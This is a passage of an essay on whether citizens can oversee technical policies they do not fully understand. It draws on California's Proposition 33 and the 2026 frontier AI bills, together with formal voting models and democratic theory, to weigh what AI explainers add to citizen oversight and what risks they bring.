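# Can citizens oversee policies they do not understand, and do AI explainers help?

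## What overseeing a policy asks of citizens

Popular oversight is the ability of citizens to notice, judge and correct what a government does. Democracies give people several ways to exercise it, chiefly elections and referendums, and all of them assume that citizens can form some view of the policy. But much modern policy is too technical for most people to follow in detail. Critics of democracy since Plato have treated the ignorance of ordinary citizens as a reason to doubt that they should rule. Defenders reply that voters can oversee a policy without knowing what an official knows. Some AI systems now explain policies to citizens, while others help groups find common ground or summarize public opinion for officials. Whether they help depends on what oversight requires, which is easiest to see in an ordinary ballot measure.

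### Proposition 33 and the voter guide

On 5 November 2024 Californians voted on Proposition 33, which would have repealed the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act of 1995 and stopped the state from limiting local rent control in future. The act bars cities and counties from controlling the rent of single-family homes, condominiums and anything first occupied after 1 February 1995, and generally from capping what a landlord charges a new tenant. The California Secretary of State (2024) told voters in a one-sentence summary that, after a yes vote, state law would no longer limit the kinds of rent control that cities and counties could have. Voters rejected the measure, with 39.98% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 33, Prohibit State Limitations on Local Rent Control Initiative (2024)*.

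Voters who wanted more than one line had an official guide, which the state sends out before each election. The 2024 edition ran to 144 pages, with four or five on each measure. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports a survey of 1,463 California voters, conducted in October 2024 for a trial of a chatbot built on the guide. In the survey, 89% said they had received the guide. Of those, 54% said they usually or always read it, 29% said they read only a few pages, and 44% found it clear. Regular readers were therefore a little under half of the whole sample. The true share among all voters may well be lower, because people tend to overstate this sort of diligence and the sample, which came from an online survey company, was mostly highly educated.

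A voter who did open the guide had three separate tasks: judging the proposal in advance, the results afterwards, and whether the people in office deserved trust.

Judging the proposal in advance requires knowing the existing law, what the measure would change, and what would probably follow. The guide's pages on the measure, the California Secretary of State's *Expands Local Governments’ Authority to Enact Rent Control on Residential Property*, include an analysis by the Legislative Analyst, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The analyst expected some tenants in rent-controlled homes to pay less and some tenants elsewhere to pay more. The analyst also expected some renters to move less often, fewer homes to be available to rent, and rental property to lose value. Local property tax revenue would eventually fall by at least tens of millions of dollars a year, which is less than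 half of one per cent of the total. The analyst did not estimate the size of the effects on renters and landlords, because the measure itself changed no local law and each city would have had to act separately. So even a voter who understood the whole analysis still had to predict what her own city council would do.

She also had to settle a legal dispute. Opponents argued that the measure could in effect overturn more than 100 state housing laws. Supporters answered that it was "just 23 words" long and only restored the powers cities had before 1995. The short text did not help her much, because the two sides disagreed about how broadly courts would interpret it.

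To judge results afterwards, citizens need different knowledge. They need to know what happened to rents and why. Because the measure failed, Californians could observe only what happened under the old law. If it had passed, a tenant would have seen her own rent but not the homes that owners sold instead of letting, and she could not have directly observed what rents would have been without the measure. The analyst attributes California's high rents mainly to a housing shortage, and a shortage can easily hide or mimic the effect of a rent law. Voters did have some experience to draw on. About a quarter of Californians already lived in places with local rent control, and opponents reminded readers of the guide that nearly 60% of voters had rejected similar measures in 2018 and 2020.

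Voters had to judge more directly than usual whether they trusted their local government, because the measure would have moved power to it from the state. A tenant who liked rent control but thought her council incompetent had a reason to vote no. She needed to know something about the council's record and the interests around it, and similar things about the campaigners telling her how to vote. Many voters rely for this on an information shortcut, a simple signal such as an endorsement or a party label that they use in place of detailed knowledge.

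The shortcuts conflicted on Proposition 33. The California Democratic Party supported the measure, while Toni Atkins, a Democrat who had led the state senate, opposed it. Groups of veterans and of older people signed the arguments on both sides. Money was a clearer signal. The California Secretary of State's list of the largest contributions included four from the California Apartment Association, a landlords' group, totaling $20 million. But this helped only voters who knew whom the association represents and which side it was on. The voter guide's argument pages also carried a warning that no official agency had checked them for accuracy.

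### A harder case: the frontier AI bills of 2026

Citizens have much less direct experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, than of rent, which people pay every month. In early December 2026, three proposals to regulate frontier AI developers were competing in the United States Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

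The proposals differ in how they would regulate AI developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government's AI testing centre require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

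To choose between these in advance, a citizen would need to judge whether government staff or outside auditors test models better, whether any test reliably finds a dangerous model, and whether anyone can measure "growth in capabilities" well enough to cap it. After four years of learning from experts and companies, Schiff wrote "I'm far from an expert" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He introduced his bill less than three months later, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

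A one-line summary worked tolerably for rent control but helps little here. The stated purpose of the original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, and that description fits all three rivals. The texts also keep changing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and became a separate bill seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026. Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined it.

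Expert advice on such a text can be correct and still become outdated. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because one provision overrode so many state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a citizen who had adopted Bullock's conclusion in July would have had to reconsider it.

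Voters would wait a long time to see most results from the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, giving voters at most a few months of experience with them before that November's presidential election. The law aims to prevent disasters, and a year without one could mean that it had worked, but also that it had never been necessary or that everyone had been lucky. The bill would make its effects somewhat easier to judge by creating evidence. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would bring mandatory incident reporting and more transparency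 from developers. Most citizens would still depend on someone else to interpret the reports.

Citizens then have to rely heavily on trust, in a field where many of the best-informed people work for the companies under regulation. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Its spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. The two accounts are compatible, since a law can require plenty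 of testing and still give the government little power to act on the results. A citizen who heard only the spokesperson's list would have no reason to ask about that power.

Americans will not vote on any of these bills directly. They can only choose the representatives who do, so the one judgement they have to make is about office-holders.

### Three standards of competence

According to recent work in political science and democratic theory, how well citizens must perform these tasks to count as competent depends on what one thinks democracy is for. This work distinguishes three standards.

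A political system is *reliable* if its decisions do not ignore knowable facts in ways that harm citizens' interests. This standard is independent of democracy, so it can also be applied to a council of experts. It may therefore require less of individual citizens than it seems to. A defender of democracy only has to show that democratic decisions are generally better than those of the alternatives, which could be true even if most voters know fairly little.

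*Accountability* concerns control over those in power. It requires citizens to connect political causes with their consequences, so that they blame and reward the right people. Wise rulers whom nobody can remove could govern a country well without accountability. Accountability and reliability require some of the same knowledge, because voters often have to know what a policy did before they can blame anyone for it.

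*Inclusive equality* concerns how citizens relate to one another. It requires them to have a reasonably accurate idea of what their fellow citizens believe and want, and to be willing to accept the outcome of a fair procedure. Theorists disagree about how demanding this is. On a minimal view, an equal vote treats people fairly whatever they think of each other, so they need to know hardly anything. Others reply that, in practice, people who come to believe the other side has no commitment to fair procedures tend to abandon those procedures too.

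The same person can meet one standard and fail another. Imagine a tenant in Los Angeles whose flat dates from 2005. Her view of rent control is reliable, since the effects she expects match the Legislative Analyst's forecast. But she holds the wrong person accountable. She votes against her council member because the city has never brought her building under its rent control, not realising that Costa-Hawkins forbids the city to do so. Her neighbour knows which government is responsible, but his view of the policy is unreliable. He expects rent control to make every flat cheaper, including those it does not cover, where the analyst expected some rents to rise.

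Either of them could fail on inclusive equality by believing the campaign's harsher claims. Supporters of Proposition 33 wrote in the guide about academics and non-profits "for hire", and opponents called the measure's main backer a slumlord. Someone who concludes that everyone on the other side is corrupt or bought has misjudged millions of fellow citizens, even if she understands housing law well.

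Of the three tasks, judging a policy in advance draws mostly on the knowledge that reliability requires, and judging its results draws mostly on the knowledge that accountability requires. Judgements about trust need some of both. A measure of "how much voters know" can therefore miss the kind of knowledge that matters for a given standard.

### Channels of oversight and the roles of AI

Citizens exercise oversight through four main channels, which differ in how much they allow people to express and in who learns from whom.

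| Channel | What citizens do | How information travels |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Choose who holds office | From citizens to government, in one vote that covers every policy at once |
| Referendum | Accept or reject a particular measure | From citizens to government, as a yes or no to a text that others wrote |
| Consultation | Send officials comments on a plan, which the officials then decide | From citizens to officials, in detail and sometimes in great bulk |
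| Minipublic | Study and discuss a public question in a group, usually chosen by lot | From experts to members, between members, then out to officials or other voters |

Minipublics come in several forms. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic that meets over several days or months, hears experts and makes recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing material and a chance to discuss the issue, and then survey them again.

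AI systems can take on three roles in these channels, carrying information from institutions to citizens, among citizens, or from citizens to officials. An AI explainer, usually a chatbot, tells citizens about the content of a policy, ballot measure or party position and the effects it would have. An AI mediator takes in the views of people in a discussion and drafts statements meant to express what they can agree on. A public-input summariser condenses many citizens' comments for officials.

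The direction matters because it determines who can catch a mistake. A citizen who doubts an explainer's account of Proposition 33 can check it against the guide, if she takes the trouble. Participants in a mediated discussion can read the draft statement and object that it omits their point. Someone whose comment is left out of a summary for officials may never find out unless the officials publish both the comments and the summary.

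An explainer also helps more with some of the three tasks than with others. It can readily help citizens judge a policy in advance, because much of the difficulty there is finding and understanding a text. Its help in judging results is limited by the available evidence, which for frontier AI may be thin for years. It can help citizens decide whom to trust by reporting voting records and campaign funding, but it is also one more source whose reliability they have to assess. This problem is acute for the AI bills, because a voter who asks a leading commercial chatbot to compare them is using the product of a company the bills would regulate.

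## Formal models of voters who rely on other people's knowledge

A voter who studies a ballot measure pays the whole cost of doing so herself, and her one vote will almost certainly not change the result. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, listed the resulting "rational ignorance" among the main effects of costly information on a democracy. The reasoning fits in one line. A purely self-interested voter should study a measure only if

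*P* × *B* > *C*

where *P* is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, *B* is what the better outcome is worth to her, and *C* is the cost of working out which outcome is better. The left side is, if anything, too generous, since it assumes that studying would turn a wrong vote into a right one.

Suppose that *P* is one in a million and that a tenant would gain $5,000 from the better outcome. Her expected benefit is half a cent. If her time is worth $20 an hour, spending three hours on the voter guide costs her $60, so she would need to gain more than $60 million from the better outcome to justify the reading. In his book of the same year, Downs adds that a well-informed electorate benefits everyone, including those who did not read (quoted by DBx 2017 on the blog Cafe Hayek). Each voter therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and if they all do, the electorate is not well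 informed.

An AI explainer lowers *C*. Ten minutes with a chatbot cost the same tenant about $3, which is still more than 600 times her expected benefit, so the explainer doesn't change the decision of a purely selfish voter. It can change the decision of someone who cares a little about other people. If the better outcome is worth $100 to each of ten million residents, and the tenant values a dollar for a stranger at one cent, *B* becomes $10 million and *P* × *B* becomes $10, so she would ask the chatbot but not read the guide.

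Downs also described a problem with information that voters can get easily. The people most willing to supply it usually want a particular decision, so they pass on the facts that help their side and leave out the rest. They can sway votes this way without saying anything false, and those with more money can sway more votes.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators face a similar difficulty with the agencies they create, since no member of Congress can follow everything a regulator does. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described two kinds of oversight. In the "police patrol" kind, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. This is direct but takes a lot of resources. In the "fire alarm" kind, Congress sets up a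 system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain when something goes wrong.

A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore still be in control, provided the alarms work. Voters can save effort in the same way. Someone who reads the whole guide is on patrol, while someone who waits to hear whether the tenants' union or the landlords object is relying on alarms. Relying on alarms takes little effort, but they go off only where an organised group has noticed a harm and has a reason to speak up, and an interest group may also raise a false alarm.

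An AI explainer makes patrols take much less effort, but it is a poor alarm. An ordinary chatbot responds to questions, and a voter who does not know that a bill contains a troubling clause will probably not ask about it. She still needs a journalist, a rival politician or a campaign group to alert her to it.

Political scientists disagreed about whether legislators could control bureaucrats who knew more than they did. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) described one camp that expected expert bureaucrats to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating meant giving up control, and another that simply assumed oversight was sufficient. Settling the disagreement requires knowing when a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who may be lying.

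### When a listener can learn from a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of slides on his 1998 book with McCubbins, Lupia (2004) models a voter who must choose between two options without knowing which is better for her. A speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that the first option is "better" or "worse". She estimates the probability *c* that he shares her interests and the probability *k* that he knows the answer. If she will believe him, a speaker who knows the answer tells the truth when he shares her interests and lies when his interests are opposed to hers. A speaker who does not know the answer says whatever he expects to bring about the result he prefers.

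Lupia proves that, without outside help, the voter can sensibly take the speaker at his word only if *c* is above one half and *k* is above zero. The reason is easy to see when she starts out with no idea which option is better. By following the speaker she then chooses correctly with probability

½ + *k*(*c* − ½).

With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, that is 65%. With *c* = 0.5, it is 50% however much the speaker knows, because he is as likely to use his knowledge against her as for her. A voter who already has an opinion needs more trust in the speaker before changing her mind. If she is 70% sure of one option and either mistake would be equally bad for her, she should let a fully informed speaker change her mind only if he is more than 70% likely to share her interests.

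Outside forces can give a voter reason to trust a speaker who may not share her interests. A penalty for lying deters some lies. If speaking takes effort, a speaker who makes that effort shows that the outcome matters to him. Verification, in the model, means that with some probability *v* the truth replaces whatever the speaker said. If a well-informed speaker is only 20% likely to share the voter's interests, she would do better to ignore him when there is no verification. But if *v* is one half, she should follow him, because she will be right 60% of the time. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers can cross-examine them and the state can prosecute perjury.

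To be persuaded, a voter only has to believe that a speaker is knowledgeable and shares her interests, but for her to choose well, those beliefs must also be correct, unless she already knew enough. Lupia calls a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information, a standard he had already applied to California's insurance ballot measures in a 1994 study.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a laboratory. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another subject advised them, and earned money in some rounds when the prediction was right and in others when it was wrong. The experimenters also varied whether the adviser faced a penalty for lying, a cost for speaking or a chance of being checked. According to Wikisum's *Lupia and McCubbins*, a graduate student's notes on their book, the results confirmed all the hypotheses. Coin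 tosses don't involve party loyalty. A telephone experiment with 1,464 people came closer to politics by telling some of them that Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, two talk show hosts, supported or opposed spending on prisons. Lupia concluded that the host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that shared ideology mattered only through these perceptions.

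### The conditions applied to an AI explainer

An AI explainer can fairly easily give accurate answers about the text of a measure, especially if its developers have supplied the official guide. Predicting the measure's effects is harder, and on Proposition 33 even the Legislative Analyst declined to estimate their size. The voter's main difficulty is telling reliable answers from unreliable ones. A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so its style gives her little help in estimating *k*.

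Shared interests here means interests the voter shares with the people who build the system and pay for it. A large AI developer has no obvious stake in California rent control, but it has a direct stake in the frontier AI bills, so a voter might reasonably put *c* below one half for some clauses of those bills. Commercial developers also want people to keep using their products, and agreeable answers may serve that goal as well as accurate ones.

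Penalties for false statements are a weaker check on chatbots than on human campaigners. A false claim in the voter guide reaches millions of readers, including the other side, while a chatbot gives a false answer to one person in a private conversation. The chatbot's developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit over false answers, but only if somebody gathers examples of them.

Costly effort hardly works as a signal when the speaker is a chatbot. The California Apartment Association's $20 million contribution showed how much the result mattered to landlords. But a chatbot can produce five careful-looking pages almost as easily as one line, so length and polish no longer suggest that anyone thought the subject was worth the effort.

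Verification is the most promising of the outside forces. An explainer can link each claim to a passage in the guide, and auditors can ask it the same question thousands of times, which nobody can do with a newspaper columnist. But *v* in the model is the share of statements that someone corrects, so links that no one follows leave it at zero.

### The jury theorem and the common source

A source can also be good for each voter who uses it and bad for the electorate. The classic result on group decisions is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote between two options, that one option is right, and that each person independently picks it with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum of

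C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

over every *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) counts the ways of choosing *j* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as *n* grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs only 501 votes, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

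If 300 of them follow a single AI explainer that is right 80% of the time, average individual accuracy rises to about 62%. But when the explainer is wrong, all 300 are wrong together. For the majority to be right, 501 of the other 701 would then have to vote correctly, and on average only about 386 do. The majority is therefore right only when the explainer is right, which is about 80% of the time.

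| Voters who follow the explainer | Average individual accuracy | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 99% |
| 91 | 57% | 90% |
| 150 | 59% | 80% |
| 300 | 62% | 80% |

Let *s* be the share of followers. When the explainer is wrong, only the other voters cast correct votes, which average 0.55(1 − *s*) of the total. These form a majority only if 0.55(1 − *s*) > 0.5, so the turning point is *s* = 1 − 0.5/0.55, which is one eleventh, or about 9%. At that share, which is 91 voters, the outcome is a toss-up whenever the explainer is wrong. In general the turning point is 1 − 1/(2*p*). It does not depend on the size of the electorate, though the change from safe to unsafe is more abrupt in a larger one.

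The result depends on several assumptions. One is the accuracy of the independent voters. The limit is about 2% if they are right 51% of the time and 29% if they are right 70% of the time. Another is that all the followers receive the same answer. If each of the 300 followers had their own adviser, also 80% accurate but with independent errors, the majority would almost never be wrong. With three explainers whose errors were independent, and 100 followers each, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. Real chatbots are probably equivalent to between one and three independent sources, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

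The most doubtful assumption is that voters are independent, since they already share newspapers, parties and rumours. If the 300 voters had previously followed a party endorsement that was right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right about 60% of the time, and switching to the explainer would have raised that to 80%. The example therefore suggests that an explainer does harm when it replaces many separate judgements but helps when it replaces a less accurate shared source.

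Independent voters may also do no better than a coin toss. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) showed that this can happen to reasonable and informed people when their evidence is asymmetric, even if nobody misleads them. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and 40% of citizens come across a warning sign if it is dangerous, but only 10% if it is safe. Someone who sees no sign correctly concludes that the technology is probably safe. But if it is in fact dangerous, 60% of citizens will conclude this, and a large electorate will almost certainly vote the wrong way. Experts with the same kind of evidence would make the same mistake, which is why Cato considers the problem as much a threat to rule by experts as to democracy. A common source helps in this case, because the majority tends to be right once just over a sixth of voters follow an explainer that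 correctly identifies the danger.

### Better-informed voters and worse government

The models so far hold the government's behaviour fixed, but politicians respond to what voters can see. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* models an official who makes one decision before an election. The winner of the election then makes a second decision. Each decision has two options. Voters believe one of them, the popular one, is right with probability *p*, while the official knows which is right. With probability π she wants what voters would want if they knew as much as she does, and otherwise she wants the opposite. She also enjoys holding office.

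If an official values re-election more than getting her way now, and voters cannot find out before the election whether her decision was right, she always chooses the popular option. Even an official who wants the best for voters panders in this way, knowing that the popular option is sometimes wrong. With *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.8, voters can expect 1.4 right decisions out of two. An official who never faced re-election would give them 1.6, because she would use what she knows. If voters decided both questions by referendum, they would get 1.2.

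An explainer that improved public opinion enough to raise *p* to 0.75 would help somewhat, but the pandering official would still make fewer right decisions (1.55) than the unaccountable one. Accountability also makes an official less likely to put effort into finding the right answer, since she might lose her job for acting on it. Maskin and Tirole infer that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials.

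In this model voters can see the decision but cannot tell whether it was right. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) isolated the harm that letting voters see the decision can cause. Its worked example can be restated as one about an official who must say whether a danger is real, when the odds are even. Half of all officials are able and half are not. Able officials always recognise a real danger, but when there is none their evidence is random. The other officials' evidence is random in either case. An official who sees evidence of danger is therefore more likely to be able than one who does not.

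If voters learn only whether the official was right, she does best to follow her evidence, and she is right five times out of eight. If they also see what she decided, an official whose evidence points to safety has a reason to announce a danger anyway. She looks competent if the danger is real, and if it isn't, she looks no worse than if she had correctly said there was none. Every official then announces a danger, so officials are right half the time and voters learn nothing about who is competent.

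In the main model of *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014), the incumbent is either a moderate, who always chooses the policy the voter likes best, or an extremist, who would rather choose a different one. An informed voter sees the policy, while an uninformed voter knows only how well off he is, which depends on both the policy and luck.

An informed voter replaces any politician who deviates even slightly from his ideal policy. An extremist who faces him therefore either imitates a moderate completely or gives up on re-election and does exactly what she wants. With an uninformed voter, a small concession slightly raises her chance of re-election, so she moves part of the way towards his ideal. The table shows a case in which half of all politicians are extremists whose ideal lies one unit from the voter's. His loss is the square of the distance between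 the policy and his ideal, so lower figures are better for him.

| Weight on the next term | What the voter sees | Loss this term | Loss next term | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The policy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | Only his own welfare | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | The policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | Only his own welfare | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

If the next term matters little, the extremist facing an informed voter enacts the policy she prefers. The voter recognizes that she is an extremist and replaces her, which gives him an even chance of a moderate next term, but the harm done this term outweighs that gain. If the next term matters more, she imitates a moderate perfectly. The voter then learns nothing about her, but he gets an excellent policy now and is better off overall than if he had been uninformed.

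Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that evidence about voters alone, whether flattering or not, cannot show how well a democracy works. They do not conclude that voters should know less. In these models, an informed voter would always do at least as well as an uninformed one if politicians did not adjust their behaviour.

### When information does help

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters gain most from learning before the election whether the official's first decision was right. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and δ the value to the official of staying in office relative to getting her way now. If δ*q* exceeds 1, there is an equilibrium in which she makes the right first decision whatever her own preferences, because she expects voters to find out. With δ = 2, *q* must be above one half. In the earlier example, voters would then get 1.8 right decisions out of two on average, more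 than from the unaccountable official. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluation bodies as one way to raise *q*.

Prat also found that the more likely voters are to see the consequences of an official's decisions, the safer it is to publish those decisions, because an official who ignores her evidence in order to look able risks visible failure. Publishing decisions is beneficial if able officials are good at recognising both situations. In his example, it does no harm if they correctly recognise safety at least three times in four, and it then helps voters tell able officials from the rest. Maskin and Tirole's later model, in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, supports a similar conclusion about public spending. When voters cannot see how favours to interest groups affect the deficit, an elected official overspends to win support. A visible deficit may lead her to show restraint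 if voters are unsure how much she likes to spend.

These conditions affect which questions an AI explainer should be good at answering. It can most easily report how a representative voted, which is information about actions. On rent control, it could also report what happened to rents in cities that tried similar policies. For the frontier AI bills, there may be almost no results to report before the next election, and a voter who knows only that her representative supported the popular-sounding bill gives that representative a reason to do so again.

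## Arguments over whether relying on an explainer is still self-government

In the formal models, a voter who follows a knowledgeable adviser with the same interests loses nothing, because only getting the better policy counts. Many philosophers think it also matters whether the decision is in some sense her own. They disagree about how much thinking citizens must do for themselves to make a decision their own, and a few doubt that it matters at all.

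### Rule by the competent or by everyone

In *Against democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan, the best-known doubter, judges democracy by its results and finds them not good enough. He argues that citizens have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to a fair trial. He therefore takes seriously epistocracy, a system that ties political power to knowledge, for example by limiting the vote to people who pass a test.

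The philosopher David Estlund set out a case for epistocracy in order to reject it. In Danaher's restatement (*The Threat of Algocracy*, 2016), the case is that some political outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, that some people in any society know better than the rest which these are, and that decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund answers that anyone who exercises power over others owes them a justification they can accept, and that superior knowledge is not enough. In a 2011 comment on the blog Econlib, Brennan replied that he needs only a weaker principle, which is that even if expertise gives nobody a right to rule, a person's incompetence is still a reason not to force others to accept that person's power.

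That leaves the problem of deciding who is incompetent. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, describe two common objections, that reasonable people will disagree about who knows best and that the chosen group may be biased. Even if every question on an economics test were fair, the test could still exclude mostly poorer tenants from a vote on rent control. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, accuses Brennan of mistaking competence for trustworthiness. In Lupia's terms, a test measures what voters know but not whose interests they share. This worry has some historical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965.

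In an earlier article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan concedes that restricting the vote is also unjust, because not every reasonable person could accept the basis on which it distributes power. But he argues that universal suffrage is more unjust. That comparison depends partly on how badly ordinary voters decide and whether a test would pick out better ones. A contributor to a symposium on his book, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, suspects that nobody knows enough to make epistocracy work well. Landa and Pevnick defend representative democracy as a special form of epistocracy.

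Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, also cares about good decisions but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues, according to Lazar and Manuali's *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), that democratic procedures pool knowledge scattered among many people and let them correct one another. On rent control, for example, a tenant may know how landlords get round the rules, and a builder may know why he has left a site empty. Since nobody can tell in advance whose knowledge a decision will need, it is safer to include everyone than to pick the cleverest people.

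Landemore's case relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a varied group solves a problem better than a group of the best individual solvers. One condition is that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better once they see both, but in politics people often don't. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, objects that a representative sample of citizens would contain nearly all the useful variety, so the argument gives no reason to include the millions outside it. Landemore has largely embraced this consequence, and her later work proposes giving real power to assemblies chosen by lot. Lafont thinks citizens belong in the decision, whether or not they know anything useful, because the law will coerce them.

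If Landemore is right about variety, a widely shared AI explainer could do harm even when its answers are correct. People who all start from the same summary may stop mentioning the odd local facts it left out.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, Thomas Christiano (2012) asks how a society can divide intellectual labour while its members still treat each other as equals. He proposes that ordinary citizens choose a policy's aims and that people with specialised knowledge do much of the work of finding the means. According to a critic on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), this division is appealing because citizens would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to know the best means, but Christiano thinks they can already deliberate competently about what government should try to achieve.

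An AI explainer seems to fit this division well. The voter says what she wants, and the explainer tells her which measure would achieve it.

Proposition 33 shows where this becomes difficult. Suppose all Californians shared the aim of affordable housing. The Legislative Analyst forecast that the measure would help some tenants and hurt others. Paying for new construction instead would help different people, several years later and at taxpayers' expense. To choose between the two, someone has to make judgements that economics can inform but not settle: how much today's tenants matter compared with people who will be looking for a flat in ten years, and how much it is worth to let people stay in their neighbourhoods.

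A defender of Christiano can reply that these are more detailed aims, which citizens should rank before handing over to the experts. But people often cannot rank aims until they know what they would have to give up for each. A voter who puts stability ahead of low rents may reconsider on learning that stability would cost her daughter $100 a month. The division of labour can still work if experts return with a set of options and their trade-offs, and citizens then revise their aims, perhaps more than once. Lafont similarly argues that experts at central banks may set interest rates, provided that citizens have first settled the priorities, such as preventing unemployment and inflation. Even then, an instruction to keep both low does not settle how many jobs to give up for a faster fall in inflation.

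An explainer can go from advising on means to choosing aims without anyone noticing. If a voter asks whether a measure would make housing more affordable, a plain yes depends on a judgment about whose rent counts. She can make that judgment herself only if the answer includes who would pay less and who would pay more.

### Blind deference

Blind deference usually means accepting another's judgement with no means of checking or contesting it. Cristina Lafont made it the central charge in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, where she accuses both rule by experts and rule by lottery of requiring it. Her own definition is different, and she clarified it in a reply to critics. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three things that people might mean:

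- **Politically blind:** the citizen has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself, after thinking about it with the relevant information.
- **Reflectively blind:** she has no reason of any kind for deferring to this person or body.
- **Informationally blind:** she knows nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to political blindness, such as picking a representative by tossing a coin. Lafont does not object to voters who know nothing about housing law but follow a tenants' union because they share its priorities.

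Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, thinks that Lafont neglects the many reasonable ways in which people take account of what others think. He also asks whether deference is still blind when a citizen has a considered reason for it, such as when a philosopher has convinced her that majorities are the most likely to be right. Lafont says it is, because a correct decision might go against everything the citizen values. The citizen also couldn't make the decision her own. If she knows only that a majority approved gene editing of human embryos, she can't tell whether it is permissible because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks. Those reasons have different implications for her other beliefs, so she can obey the decision without knowing what else she should now think.

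Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont's view asks too much of ordinary people and overlooks the benefits of deferring to those who know more. Lafont can answer that avoiding blind deference is, as she puts it in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), only a minimal condition of self-government. People meet it if they have any reason, even a weak one, to expect agreement.

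But a condition this easy to meet gives little protection against a bad adviser. Lafont accepts that a citizen can be wrong about a shortcut without deferring blindly. Someone who trusts a slanted explainer because its answers sound like her own views would pass Lafont's test, and the explainer could still mislead her. The ordinary meaning of blind deference, which emphasizes checking, is more useful for AI explainers.

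Lafont's test separates two ways of using a chatbot. A voter who asks what a measure would do and applies her own priorities still makes the political decision herself. If she asks how to vote without saying anything about herself, she has no more reason to expect a suitable answer than if she had flipped a coin. Voting this way would also harm other people. Lafont imagines citizens with no opinion following a panel's recommendation, raising its share of the vote from 65% to 80%. Opponents then face what looks like overwhelming support, part of it from people who never considered the question.

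### The hollowing-out argument

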